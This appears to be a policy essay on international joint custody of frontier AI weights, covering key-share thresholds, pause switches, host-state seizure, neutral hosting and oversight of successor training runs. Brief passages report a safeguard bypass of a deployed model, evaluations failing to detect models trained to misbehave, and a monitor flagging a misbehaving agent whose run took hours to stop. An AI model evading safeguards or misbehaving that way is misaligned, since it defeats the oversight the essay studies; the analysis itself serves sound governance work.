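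The rule for unlocking the weights would differ from the rule for voting on their release. With two thirds of the votes, the United States could order a release, but the other founders could refuse to unlock the file. Six of them could also unlock it without the United States, though they would have no right to release it. Giving the United States enough extra key shares that nobody could open the file without it would bring the unlocking rule closer to the voting rule.

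### Why six of nine?

If too few holders can unlock the model, someone who captures a few of them can misuse it. If too many have to agree, the members may not be able to unlock it when they need it. Suppose each of n holders has the same chance p of being captured, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. The chance that at least k of them are captured is

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

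Capture could mean bribery, blackmail, a coup or a government that decides to break the treaty. The table uses two invented figures, a 10% chance of capture for each of nine holders and a separate 10% chance that a holder is unreachable on any given day. In the second calculation, p is 0.9, the chance of reaching a holder.

| Holders needed | Chance that captured holders can unlock the model | Chance that the members can unlock it on a given day | Days lost in a year |
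|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | nearly 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 99.9997% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.09% | 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 99.2% | 3 |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 94.7% | 19 |
| 9 | one in a billion | 38.7% | 224 |

Requiring six holders instead of five makes misuse about 14 times less likely and a failure to unlock about nine times more likely. Requiring seven would make misuse even less likely, but the service would be down for almost three weeks a year if the program that runs the model needed its key unlocked every day. Six looks like a sensible compromise for running the model. The members could reasonably require eight or nine for publishing the weights, since they would rarely need to do that and could never reverse it. But if six shares were enough to open the file, only the voting rules would enforce the higher number.

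### When holders fail together

The figure of 0.006% is too good to be true, because governments influence each other. Five of MacAskill's nine founders, including the United States, already share intelligence. If the five always acted together, anyone who captured that bloc would need just one of the other four. With the same 10% chances, the probability is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^4) \approx 3.4\%$$

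which is about 500 times higher. The members would also find it harder to unlock the model when they wanted to. If one dispute could take out the whole bloc, the chance of success on a given day would fall from 99.2% to 90%.

Pressure from outside the bloc could have the same effect. Most of the other founders depend on the United States for their defence, and it might ask them all for their shares in the same week. Even a 1% chance that it would persuade five of them at once would be more than 150 times the calculated risk.

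Key holders can also become unreachable at the same time, as happened with the internet's root key. ICANN needs three of a site's seven crypto officers at each ceremony. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of missing a ceremony, ICANN would fail to gather three about once in 5,700 ceremonies, but the pandemic prevented it from doing so for the 41st. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that spreading the roles around the world normally lowers the risk but caused the problem in this case.

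The consortium could reduce the danger from a bloc by requiring a minimum number of approvals from each group of members, such as three of the five intelligence partners and three of the other four founders. If the five acted as a bloc, the chance of misuse would be about 0.04% instead of 3.4%. However, two absences among the other four would keep the model locked, so the members could unlock it on only 94% of days even if the holders were independent.

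Members that distrust each other are in one sense better key-holders than allies, because the United States would find it harder to pressure a consortium in which China held a share. If any six of nine key shares could unlock the model, China could not block its use by refusing alone. But if three members often refused, the other six would all have to be present whenever they did.

### Many to unlock, few to stop

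Under a k-of-n lock, any n − k + 1 holders can prevent the next unlocking by withholding their shares. If unlocking takes six of nine holders, any four can block it. If the program running the model also deletes its key every day, those four could shut the service down within a day.

There are good reasons to let fewer than four members stop the model in an emergency. If they stop it by mistake, they lose some hours or days of service, but if they unlock it by mistake and the weights escape, they can't get the weights back. The country that first notices an abuse may also be its target, and it may have trouble persuading three others in time.

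MacAskill's switches would be the extreme version if every founder could use them alone. If each founder had a 1% chance per year of using them wrongly, through a hack, a mistake or a domestic crisis, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year would be 8.6%. If two founders had to act together, the chance would be 0.3%.

Blackmail is harder to quantify. Corran could threaten to switch the model off the week before Brisa's tax deadline unless Brisa dropped a tariff. The threat would grow stronger as the members came to rely on the model, and a criminal who took over Corran's switch could make the same threat.

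If pauses were temporary, a single founder could still stop the model quickly, but that power would be much less useful for blackmail. Any founder that published its reasons could stop the model for, say, 48 hours. Service would resume automatically unless two more founders agreed to extend the pause, and no founder could pause the model twice in a row for the same reason. Corran could still interrupt service for two days, but it couldn't keep the model off by itself until it got the tariff it wanted. Using a switch should not destroy any key shares, because if four of the nine holders destroyed theirs, nobody could unlock the file again.

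MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the project's chips and may destroy its own at any time. This would be much less useful for blackmail, since a founder would be destroying its own property, but it would also do much less to slow the project. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the other eight would have 22% of them, and the model could keep running on the rest. To slow the project seriously, they would need to own something like the half of the chips located outside the United States.

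### Who may use it, and who checks

Even with good rules for unlocking, most misuse of a model in joint custody would probably go through ordinary accounts. Access tiers should depend more on what a user could do with the model than on how much money they contributed, which is how the F-35 programme sorts its partners into three tiers. Nobody would receive readable weights. The public could ask a limited number of questions through filters. Hospital security teams could use a version with fewer restrictions in their own field, once their government and one other had vouched for them. Safety testers could see the unfiltered model in a supervised room. Engineers could fine-tune it only inside protected chips, and only after six founders had approved the program.

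The consortium would also need a log of who used which version and when. If every entry contained a fingerprint of the one before, deleting an entry would leave a visible break. The questions put to the model need more protection, because Brisa's foreign ministry won't use it if Arden can read what it asks. The members could encrypt the questions with the joint public key, so that reading them required several shares of the private key and a stated suspicion. A bloc with enough shares could still spy on a rival, which is an argument for having an outside judge approve each request.

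Outsiders can check a good deal without seeing secrets. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) describes the root key ceremony as a public event, where a few observers can attend in person and anyone can read the draft script beforehand. ICANN (2020) adds that all the software is open source. A consortium could likewise let auditors from non-member countries watch each vote, compare the fingerprint of the approved program with the one the chips report, and count the accounts in each tier. These auditors would have less reason than the members to hide a member's abuse.

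ICANN told the same workshop that its main design goal is to prevent undetected access. Detection helps a great deal against misuse through accounts, which the consortium can close, but it wouldn't bring back stolen weights.

Emergency rules need as much care as ordinary ones, because they are the easiest way to bypass the ordinary rules. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four steps for holding its key-signing ceremony during the pandemic.

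1. Staff would hold the ceremony in Virginia on 23 April as planned, with three officers. The head of IANA's services could give up on this.
2. Otherwise they would use only officers living in the United States. Just three of Virginia's seven did, so one illness would have been enough to stop the ceremony. ICANN's president could abandon this option if it looked impossible by 8 May.
3. Local staff would then hold the ceremony in California with no officers present, under an outside auditor and on a live stream whose viewers could raise objections.
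4. If that had not happened by 19 June, ICANN would stop signing and ask network operators around the world to turn off their checks. Only the board could choose this.

ICANN went to the third step in its sequence of options. The sequence had deadlines, and each weaker option needed approval from someone more senior, but all the approvers belonged to ICANN. The staff consulted the officers, who had no vote.

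A consortium of governments could copy the deadlines, but it should agree on the steps before any crisis and have the key-holders themselves approve each one. It should also change the order of the steps. ICANN was most afraid that the service would stop, so it gave up protections one by one to keep it running. With a dangerous model, the members should give up the service first and keep the threshold, perhaps with an exception for hospitals that run on an older, weaker version.

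Emergencies also tend to last. ICANN used its reduced procedure in April 2020, and more than two years later it announced only a partial return to face-to-face ceremonies (ICANN, 2022). If a consortium let three governments act for nine in an emergency, it would need to set a date when that permission ended, even if the emergency continued.

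## Could the country that hosts the data centres seize the model?

Voting rules and emergency procedures restrain a government only while it follows them, and at least one consortium member will have the computers, guards and power lines on its territory. In June 2026 the United States cut off users' access to two models worldwide in one evening, without sending anyone into a data centre.

### The June 2026 directive

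On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its two newest models by any foreign national, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the underlying model, only to selected organisations, and it had strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

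Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic describes a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and maintains that other public models could do the same. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a conflicting account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who called the trick serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

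On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but it left the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. These terms gave the government some influence over models that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

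The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export-control bureau uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the bureau had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that, unlike licence applications, the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

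The letter rested on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied equally to Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain, because a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

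Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control. That matters little to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, but a great deal to a consortium. If Arden had a law like the American one, it could forbid sending a usable copy to Brisa. It could also shut Brisa's and Corran's engineers and inspectors out of the system, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

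*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the effect on foreigners was most likely a by-product of the only legal tool the government had at hand. That is plausible, given that Americans lost the models too. But a host government could also use such a tool to cut off its partners deliberately.

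Courts in the host country can rule against its government, though slowly. On 27 February and 3 March 2026 the administration barred federal agencies and defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's written justification "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling came six months after the first ban, and a foreign government would find it harder than an American company to claim the same rights.

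Washington also restricted access that autumn without a formal order. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September it asked the two companies not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before American authorities had reviewed them. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported on 11 October, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would have access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying of reliance on other people's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and would be a founder in MacAskill's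 plan.

### What else a host can do

Most governments have emergency powers much broader than export controls. The US Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill government orders first, so a host with such a law could give its army priority access to a shared model. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers confiscate property in an emergency, with or without compensation. States may also expropriate foreign property outside emergencies, although international law generally requires a public purpose and compensation.

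The Netherlands is a friendly, law-abiding host, but in September 2025 its government invoked a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China had leverage because it held a part of the production process that the Dutch couldn't quickly replace.

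A government could also seek the model quietly, with a warrant. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must give American investigators with a valid warrant a customer's data, even when it is stored abroad, and a judge can forbid the company to tell the customer. A data centre in Norway run by an American company is therefore subject to the legal demands of both governments. The host country can also send in troops. It can cut the electricity, as Turkey did at the Incirlik air base in 2016, and backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most.

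### Immunity on paper

A treaty can bar a host country from entering a building on its territory. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, American officials may not enter the headquarters in New York on official duty without the Secretary-General's consent. The United States has respected that rule, but it has used its control of the border to keep people from reaching the building. It refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, so the General Assembly moved a session to Geneva, and it refused one to Mahmoud Abbas in 2025, so he spoke by video. A country hosting an AI consortium's data centre could likewise keep inspectors out without ever entering the site.

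Embassies have similar protection. Britain left Julian Assange in Ecuador's London embassy for nearly seven years, though police waited outside for much of that time. But in April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Such raids are rare mainly because every government has embassies abroad that others could raid in return. A single shared data centre lacks this deterrent, because Arden would have nothing similar on Brisa's territory that Brisa could seize in return.

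Estonia has applied the idea to computers. Since a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it has kept copies of essential government databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg data centre, which local officials may not enter without its permission. This "data embassy" is meant to keep the Estonian state working if Russia occupies the country. No dispute has tested the agreement, and Luxembourg would gain little by seizing Estonia's land register, while a host country would be far more tempted to seize a frontier model.

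Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks, is a better test because the stakes were high. Central bank reserves have some of the strongest immunity in international law. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves, which froze about €185 billion of them at Euroclear. From 2024 the EU passed most of the windfall profits from these assets on to Ukraine. But when the European Commission wanted to use the assets themselves to fund a large loan to Ukraine, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, demanded guarantees that other countries would share the liability if Russia won in court. In December 2025 EU leaders made the freeze indefinite and chose to borrow €90 billion for the loan instead.

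So Russia still owned its money but could not use it. Belgium, the host, was the most reluctant to go further, partly because foreigners trust it with their securities and partly because Euroclear had billions of euros in Russia that Moscow could take. The host of a shared model might similarly block its partners' access, which would be much easier to justify than confiscation.

The restraint on outright taking would be weaker, though. Spending Russia's reserves would have been noticed, whereas Arden could copy a model and leave the original in place. Getting the property back would also be a poor remedy. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong impounded nine Singaporean armoured vehicles in transit. Singapore insisted that they were immune as state property and got them back about two months later, but Arden could return a model and still have a copy.

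### One seizure under four designs

Suppose that three countries, Arden, Brisa and Corran, each have one share of the key to a model's weights, a two-terabyte file, and that any two shares unlock it. Arden hosts the computers. Its police take over the data centre, send the foreign inspectors home and cut the outside connection.

| Design | What Arden gets | What Brisa and Corran can still do |
|---|---|---|
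| Plain weights on site | The whole model, copied in about half an hour over a 10-gigabit link | Refuse new chips, updates and staff; impose sanctions |
| Encrypted file with outside keys, ordinary chips | A scrambled file if the model was off, the whole model if it was running | Refuse to unlock the file; restart elsewhere from an encrypted backup |
| Encrypted file with outside keys, protected chips | Answers until the key expires, then nothing unless it defeats the chips | Withhold the next key; restart elsewhere from a backup |
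| Layers split between Arden and Brisa, ordinary chips | Half the layers | Switch off Brisa's half at once; restart if they have a backup of Arden's half |

The second design is much weaker than it sounds, because a popular service is never switched off. Arden would also have no reason to send in the police first, since it could copy the weights from an ordinary machine's memory weeks earlier and go on acting as a loyal member.

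In the third design, Arden could keep collecting the model's answers to train its own model until the program next needed a key from the members. If each key lasted a day, a popular service might produce the four billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough for distillation. An hourly key would cut that to about 170 million tokens, but an hour's network failure would then stop the service for everybody. The approved program could also limit the number of answers, and Arden couldn't remove the limit without changing the program's fingerprint.

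Arden's other option would be to break the protection, which physical access makes easier. It could practise on chips of the same type bought elsewhere, but it would have to attack the real machine while the key was still in it. The members should therefore treat any unexplained loss of contact as an attack and refuse to renew the key until their inspectors have been back inside the data centre.

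The split model gives Brisa the kind of leverage that China had over Nexperia. Arden would have to rebuild the missing half by training, which would probably take more than the 40% of the original training needed in DeepMind's small experiments. Brisa would face the same temptation, and the two hosts together would have the whole model. Corran would have no part of the running model and would depend on both of them.

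None of the four designs can make Arden keep the service running. The June directive cut off access without anyone taking the weights, and encryption would not have prevented it. To recover, the other members need an encrypted copy abroad, enough key shares to decrypt it without Arden, and a contract for chips to run it on.

They also shouldn't rely on local staff to shut the model down. The order to Anthropic came with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and the company complied within hours. An engineer in Arden who received one instruction from the consortium and the opposite from the police would probably obey the police. If the program stops automatically when approvals end, staff don't have to choose between the two.

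### Looking for a neutral host

An obvious response is to put the computers in a country that does not want to seize them and can resist others who do. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested somewhere like Singapore for their single world facility. The table assumes a site that draws one gigawatt continuously, or about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year.

| Candidate | Electricity | American chip rules since November 2026 | Record |
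|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Mostly hydro and nuclear, with winter imports; the site would add about 15% to demand | No licence based on destination | Hosts many international bodies; gave the US data on thousands of UBS accounts after 2009 |
| Norway | Usually a hydro surplus; the site would use about 6% of output | No licence based on destination | NATO member; endured six years of frozen relations with China over a Nobel prize |
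| Singapore | Nearly all from imported gas; the site would add about 15% to demand | Licence needed, except for certain US-linked parties | Stable, on good terms with Washington and Beijing; joined sanctions on Russia in 2022 |
| Gulf states | Plenty of gas and sun | Licence needed; in the United Arab Emirates, exceptions for approved entities | Iran attacked a US base in Qatar in June 2025, and Israel bombed Doha that September |
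| Treaty zone | From a neighbour | Would depend on how Washington classified it | Spain occupied the international zone of Tangier in June 1940 |

All five would depend on American chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the US rule that took effect on 19 November, which added Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a licence. Switzerland and Norway are better placed for now, but the department can add countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it, as it did with Anthropic. Chips already installed abroad can need new permission if their owner starts using them in a way the rule restricts.

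US export rules restrict renting computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. But a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a site will provide companies from embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A consortium that served Chinese companies from a neutral country would pass that limit with a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Washington could then block the site's next shipment, but it couldn't easily stop the chips already there, so a neutral host would have a few years before a chip embargo became crippling.

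Switzerland has the most experience with immunities, since it hosts the UN's European headquarters, the Red Cross and part of CERN. It has a worse record of protecting other people's secrets. In 2009, UBS agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts after the United States threatened to prosecute the bank. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, and the agencies could then read many of those countries' messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. A consortium buying security modules from a neutral country would therefore want to check them itself.

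Norway has the best power supply of the four existing states and a sovereign wealth fund large enough to make it hard to bribe. But it is an American ally that borders Russia, so neither Russia nor China would consider it neutral. It has also yielded to Chinese pressure. China froze relations after the Nobel committee honoured the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, and in 2014 Norwegian ministers declined to meet the visiting Dalai Lama. The Gulf states can build quickly and at large scale, but they rely on American protection and are within range of Iranian missiles.

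A treaty zone would have the advantage of belonging to no single state, but it would be unclear who would defend it. Several powers governed Tangier jointly from the 1920s. Spain occupied it on the day German troops entered Paris, when the other governing powers were in no position to object, and stayed until 1945.

### One neutral site or several rival ones

Spreading the computers over several countries makes it harder for one host to cut off everyone's access, but it gives more hosts the chance to take the model. If each host independently had a 2% chance per year of seizing its site, and the sites had no special protection, the yearly chance of at least one seizure would rise with each host added.

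| Arrangement | Somebody seizes a whole model | Nobody has a service |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2% |
| Three sites with a full copy each | 5.9% | About 1 in 125,000 |
| Layers split between two countries | 0.04% (both must seize) | 4% |

The 2% is invented, and the real chances wouldn't be independent. If the two hosts are allies, they might seize their halves together, so rivals make better partners for a split model. With full copies, rivalry adds to the danger, since a rival that feared Arden was about to break out would have a reason to seize its own copy first.

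With a single neutral site, inspectors would have only one building to watch, and a small host country would be less able to exploit a model it seized. But the host could still pass the model to a larger country that protects it, and every large power would concentrate its pressure there. A host that seized the only running model would also have a capability that no other country had. If several countries each hosted a copy, a host that seized its copy would escape the joint rules but gain no lead over the others. Barnard and colleagues proposed a "strategic balance" of uranium plants in 1946 for the same reason. The other hosts could also retaliate by seizing the copies on their own territory, much as countries can retaliate against each other's embassies.

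MacAskill's plan already puts half the data centres outside the United States, but Washington could pressure all the other hosts at once, as it could the key-holders. Adding a Chinese site would make that much harder, but the United States would have to license advanced chips for it, or the site would have to run on Chinese ones. With Chinese chips, the American members would have to trust a Chinese manufacturer's signature that the chips were protecting the weights, just as everybody else has to trust Nvidia's.

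The least bad arrangement is probably to run the model on protected chips and split its layers across two or three countries that are unlikely to act together. Neutral countries would then be more useful for storage than for computing. Switzerland or Luxembourg could hold key shares and an encrypted backup under an agreement like Estonia's. The backup would fit on a single disk, and storing it would not require a gigawatt of power or American chips.

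## Can custody of one model extend to the training of its successors?

Shared custody is simpler for a finished model because its weights no longer change, so the members can encrypt them once and put a backup in Luxembourg. But rival open models catch up with most models within months, so the members will soon want a better one, and holding the key to the old weights gives them little say over who builds it or how.

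Building a successor takes data, training code, knowledge of methods, skilled staff and many chips. The old weights help, either as a starting point or as a source of answers for the new model to learn from. The members can refuse to unlock the weights for that purpose, but they can't stop a laboratory that has everything else from training a new model from scratch. In the third treaty that Arden, Brisa and Corran might sign, Arden's national laboratory prepares the new versions. It could comply fully with the treaty and still choose the data, decide how the model should behave, and hand over whichever candidate it preferred.

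### Controlling a run from start to finish

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives members some say before training starts. They would need two thirds of the votes to choose the company that does the work and to set limits on the model's instructions. He suggests these limits should prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. His draft treaty does not give members a vote on whether to start a particular training run or on the training data.

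A more detailed procedure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs and supervise medium-sized ones. Before a supervised run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. On-site inspectors from both countries would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and each would have to give written approval. The treaty's technical body would agree in advance which small changes the engineers could make during the run.

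A consortium could use the same procedure for a training run it wants to succeed. Six of nine founders would approve the training program, and protected chips would prove they were running only that program.

The data is harder to approve, because nobody can read trillions of words. The members could record a fingerprint of the whole collection, so that nobody could add to it later without the others noticing. Each member could also search the data for whatever worried it most. They would also have to agree in advance on what the model tells users about disputes between members, because Brisa won't accept a model that has learned only Arden's account of their border.

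The members also need to control checkpoints, the copies that engineers save during training. A thief who stole a checkpoint from 90% of the way through training could finish the model with the remaining 10% of the computing. The Blueprint projects that the leading run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion, so finishing a checkpoint stolen at that point would cost about $110 million. The shared lock therefore has to be in place from the first day of training.

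The training program could encrypt each checkpoint with the members' joint public key before saving it. Decrypting it would then take six of the nine key shares, which could delay a restart after a chip failure, especially at night. To avoid this delay, the protected chips could keep a short-lived key of their own for restarts on site, and the joint key could protect every copy that leaves the building.

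At agreed points, perhaps after each tenth of the planned computing, the members would unlock the latest checkpoint for testing. MIRI's draft lets the technical body ask for checkpoints at any time and pause a run that shows worrying abilities. But tests can miss a great deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that standard evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

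A vote follows each test. The default outcome matters because by then the members have spent a lot of money and the laboratory will want to go on. Stopping the run unless six founders renew it would be safer than continuing it unless six object. Between votes, the short pause that a single founder could order would be useful, because nine governments would take longer to stop a run than one company does. When a monitoring system at OpenAI flagged a misbehaving agent in September 2026, a person was looking at the case within minutes, but the company still took about two and a half hours to kill the run.

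### Training without a complete copy

In most research on training across several sites, as in Project Tapestry, members can keep their data at home, but every site ends up with the whole model.

Pluralis does divide the model, but Long and colleagues have trained only small ones this way, on a single machine. Three states that divided a full-size model would have to send numbers across their borders constantly. Suppose each token requires sending 10,000 two-byte numbers at every border crossing, and the model trains on ten trillion tokens in 100 days. Each border link would then carry about 185 gigabits a second in each direction, which a few dedicated optical fibres could handle.

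The network is probably a smaller obstacle than the states' inability to inspect each other's layers, which makes it harder to tell whether one of them has tampered with its part. Each state would also know the data and the code, so it could rebuild the missing layers more easily than an outsider could. And any of the three could stop the run, just as it could stop a split model from answering questions.

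Secure multiparty computation would hide everything, but it is far too slow at this scale. The best published speed for a model with 7 billion weights is 23 seconds per token, so a single pass over one trillion tokens would take about 700,000 years. Even if processing tokens in bulk made this a thousand times faster, it would still take centuries, not counting the time needed to adjust the weights.

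For now, a consortium that wanted a frontier model would probably have to train it on protected chips at one or a few sites and accept the risks of relying on the chipmaker and the host.

### The duty not to train elsewhere

Control of one training run achieves little if a member can start another on its own. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the organisation's approval. Members must also accept oversight to verify that the new model won't be able to do much of the work of AI research.

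How strict the limit is depends on how large today's runs are. Developers publish few figures, but a run's size can be roughly estimated from its cost. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 and a run uses half the chip's top speed, the $480 million that Grok 4 cost in 2025 would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the $1.1 billion projected for 2026 would buy about 10²⁷. Both assumptions are guesses, and newer chips do more operations per dollar. By this estimate, the limit is close to the size of the largest current runs, and members could go on privately training models like those of 2025.

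A fixed limit also gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about 7.2 times on its own. If the average holds, t years from now a developer could match today's largest permitted model with

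$$\frac{10^{27}}{3^{t}} \text{ operations.}$$

The last column of the table shows how many H100 chips could do that much computing in a year at full speed. Real runs would need perhaps twice as many.

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10²⁷ run of today | H100 chips, running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10,700 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,190 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130 |
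| 7 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 |

MacAskill's proposal would let the organisation change the limit on training runs. To keep the most capable permitted models at the same level of ability, it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. By the fifth year, the ban would cover training runs about the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a model that is already public. Changing the limit isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably do it alone.

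His draft also leaves unclear whether separate runs count together toward the limit. If they don't, a member could repeatedly train an existing model further, keeping each run below the limit. MIRI's draft bans training runs from 10²⁴ operations and supervises them from 10²², with a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise the limits would end up applying to home computers. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and the restriction would be an odd rule for a consortium that exists partly to do that research.

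### How members could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. MIRI's draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find existing clusters and would update their lists every 90 days. Scher and colleagues based the limit on the fact that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, and chose a size that hobbyists wouldn't exceed by accident.

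Inspectors, cameras and power measurements inside the declared buildings would help show what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so inspectors could also insist on slow cabling at sites that only serve users. If inspectors couldn't verify how a site was being used, it would have to switch off.

A consortium with a 10²⁷ limit could begin by watching only clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but the table suggests that it would need to watch far smaller ones within a few years. The slow cables might also become ineffective, because methods that train well over poor connections would defeat them. MIRI's draft would restrict research on such methods for that reason. A consortium that spread its own training over several countries would be improving those same methods.

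Checking is harder still when neither side trusts the other's electronics. A 2026 design called the Glass Perimeter is meant to work without that trust. Everything that leaves a data centre passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass without any electronics, which sends an identical copy of the light signal to a computer belonging to the other government. That computer may send its government only a fingerprint of each answer, and the host government can check that nothing else is hidden in the message. The foreign government then picks answers at random, and in a sealed room its machine and the host's both repeat the calculations with the real weights. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

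The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction f of the answers breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

After n clean checks, the foreign government can be 95% sure that less than about 3/n of the answers broke the rules. That limit is 1% after 300 checks and 0.03% after 10,000.

This would appeal to a consortium because Brisa could check Arden's data centre without trusting an American chipmaker's signature. But the design is at an early stage and suits a model that answers questions, whereas a training run can go on for days without sending anything out of the building, and repeating part of it might tie up the whole data centre. If each site trained separately between merges, inspectors could repeat just one site's work, provided that the same calculation always gave exactly the same result.

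### When the model does the research

A member could stay below every training limit and still gain from the shared model by using it as a research assistant.

The developers' own figures suggest that current models already contribute a lot to AI development. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code it merged by November 2026. The company also rated how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at any one time. OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of a human researcher.

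Code and agent workdays measure quantity, and nobody knows how closely they track scientific progress. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and found no measured part of the work in which Claude operated fully on its own. But an average can hide a few lines of research in which AI already leads every step. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in November that internal models were probably helping Anthropic improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the most extensive outside assessment so far, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

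If the effect is anything like that large, permission to use the held model for AI research is as much a custody decision as permission to copy it. Arden's laboratory could use thousands of agents from the shared model to find training methods that Brisa's laboratory wouldn't have, then apply them in a private run within the limit. Arden would pull ahead even with all the key shares in order. MacAskill's draft has no clause on using the model for AI research.

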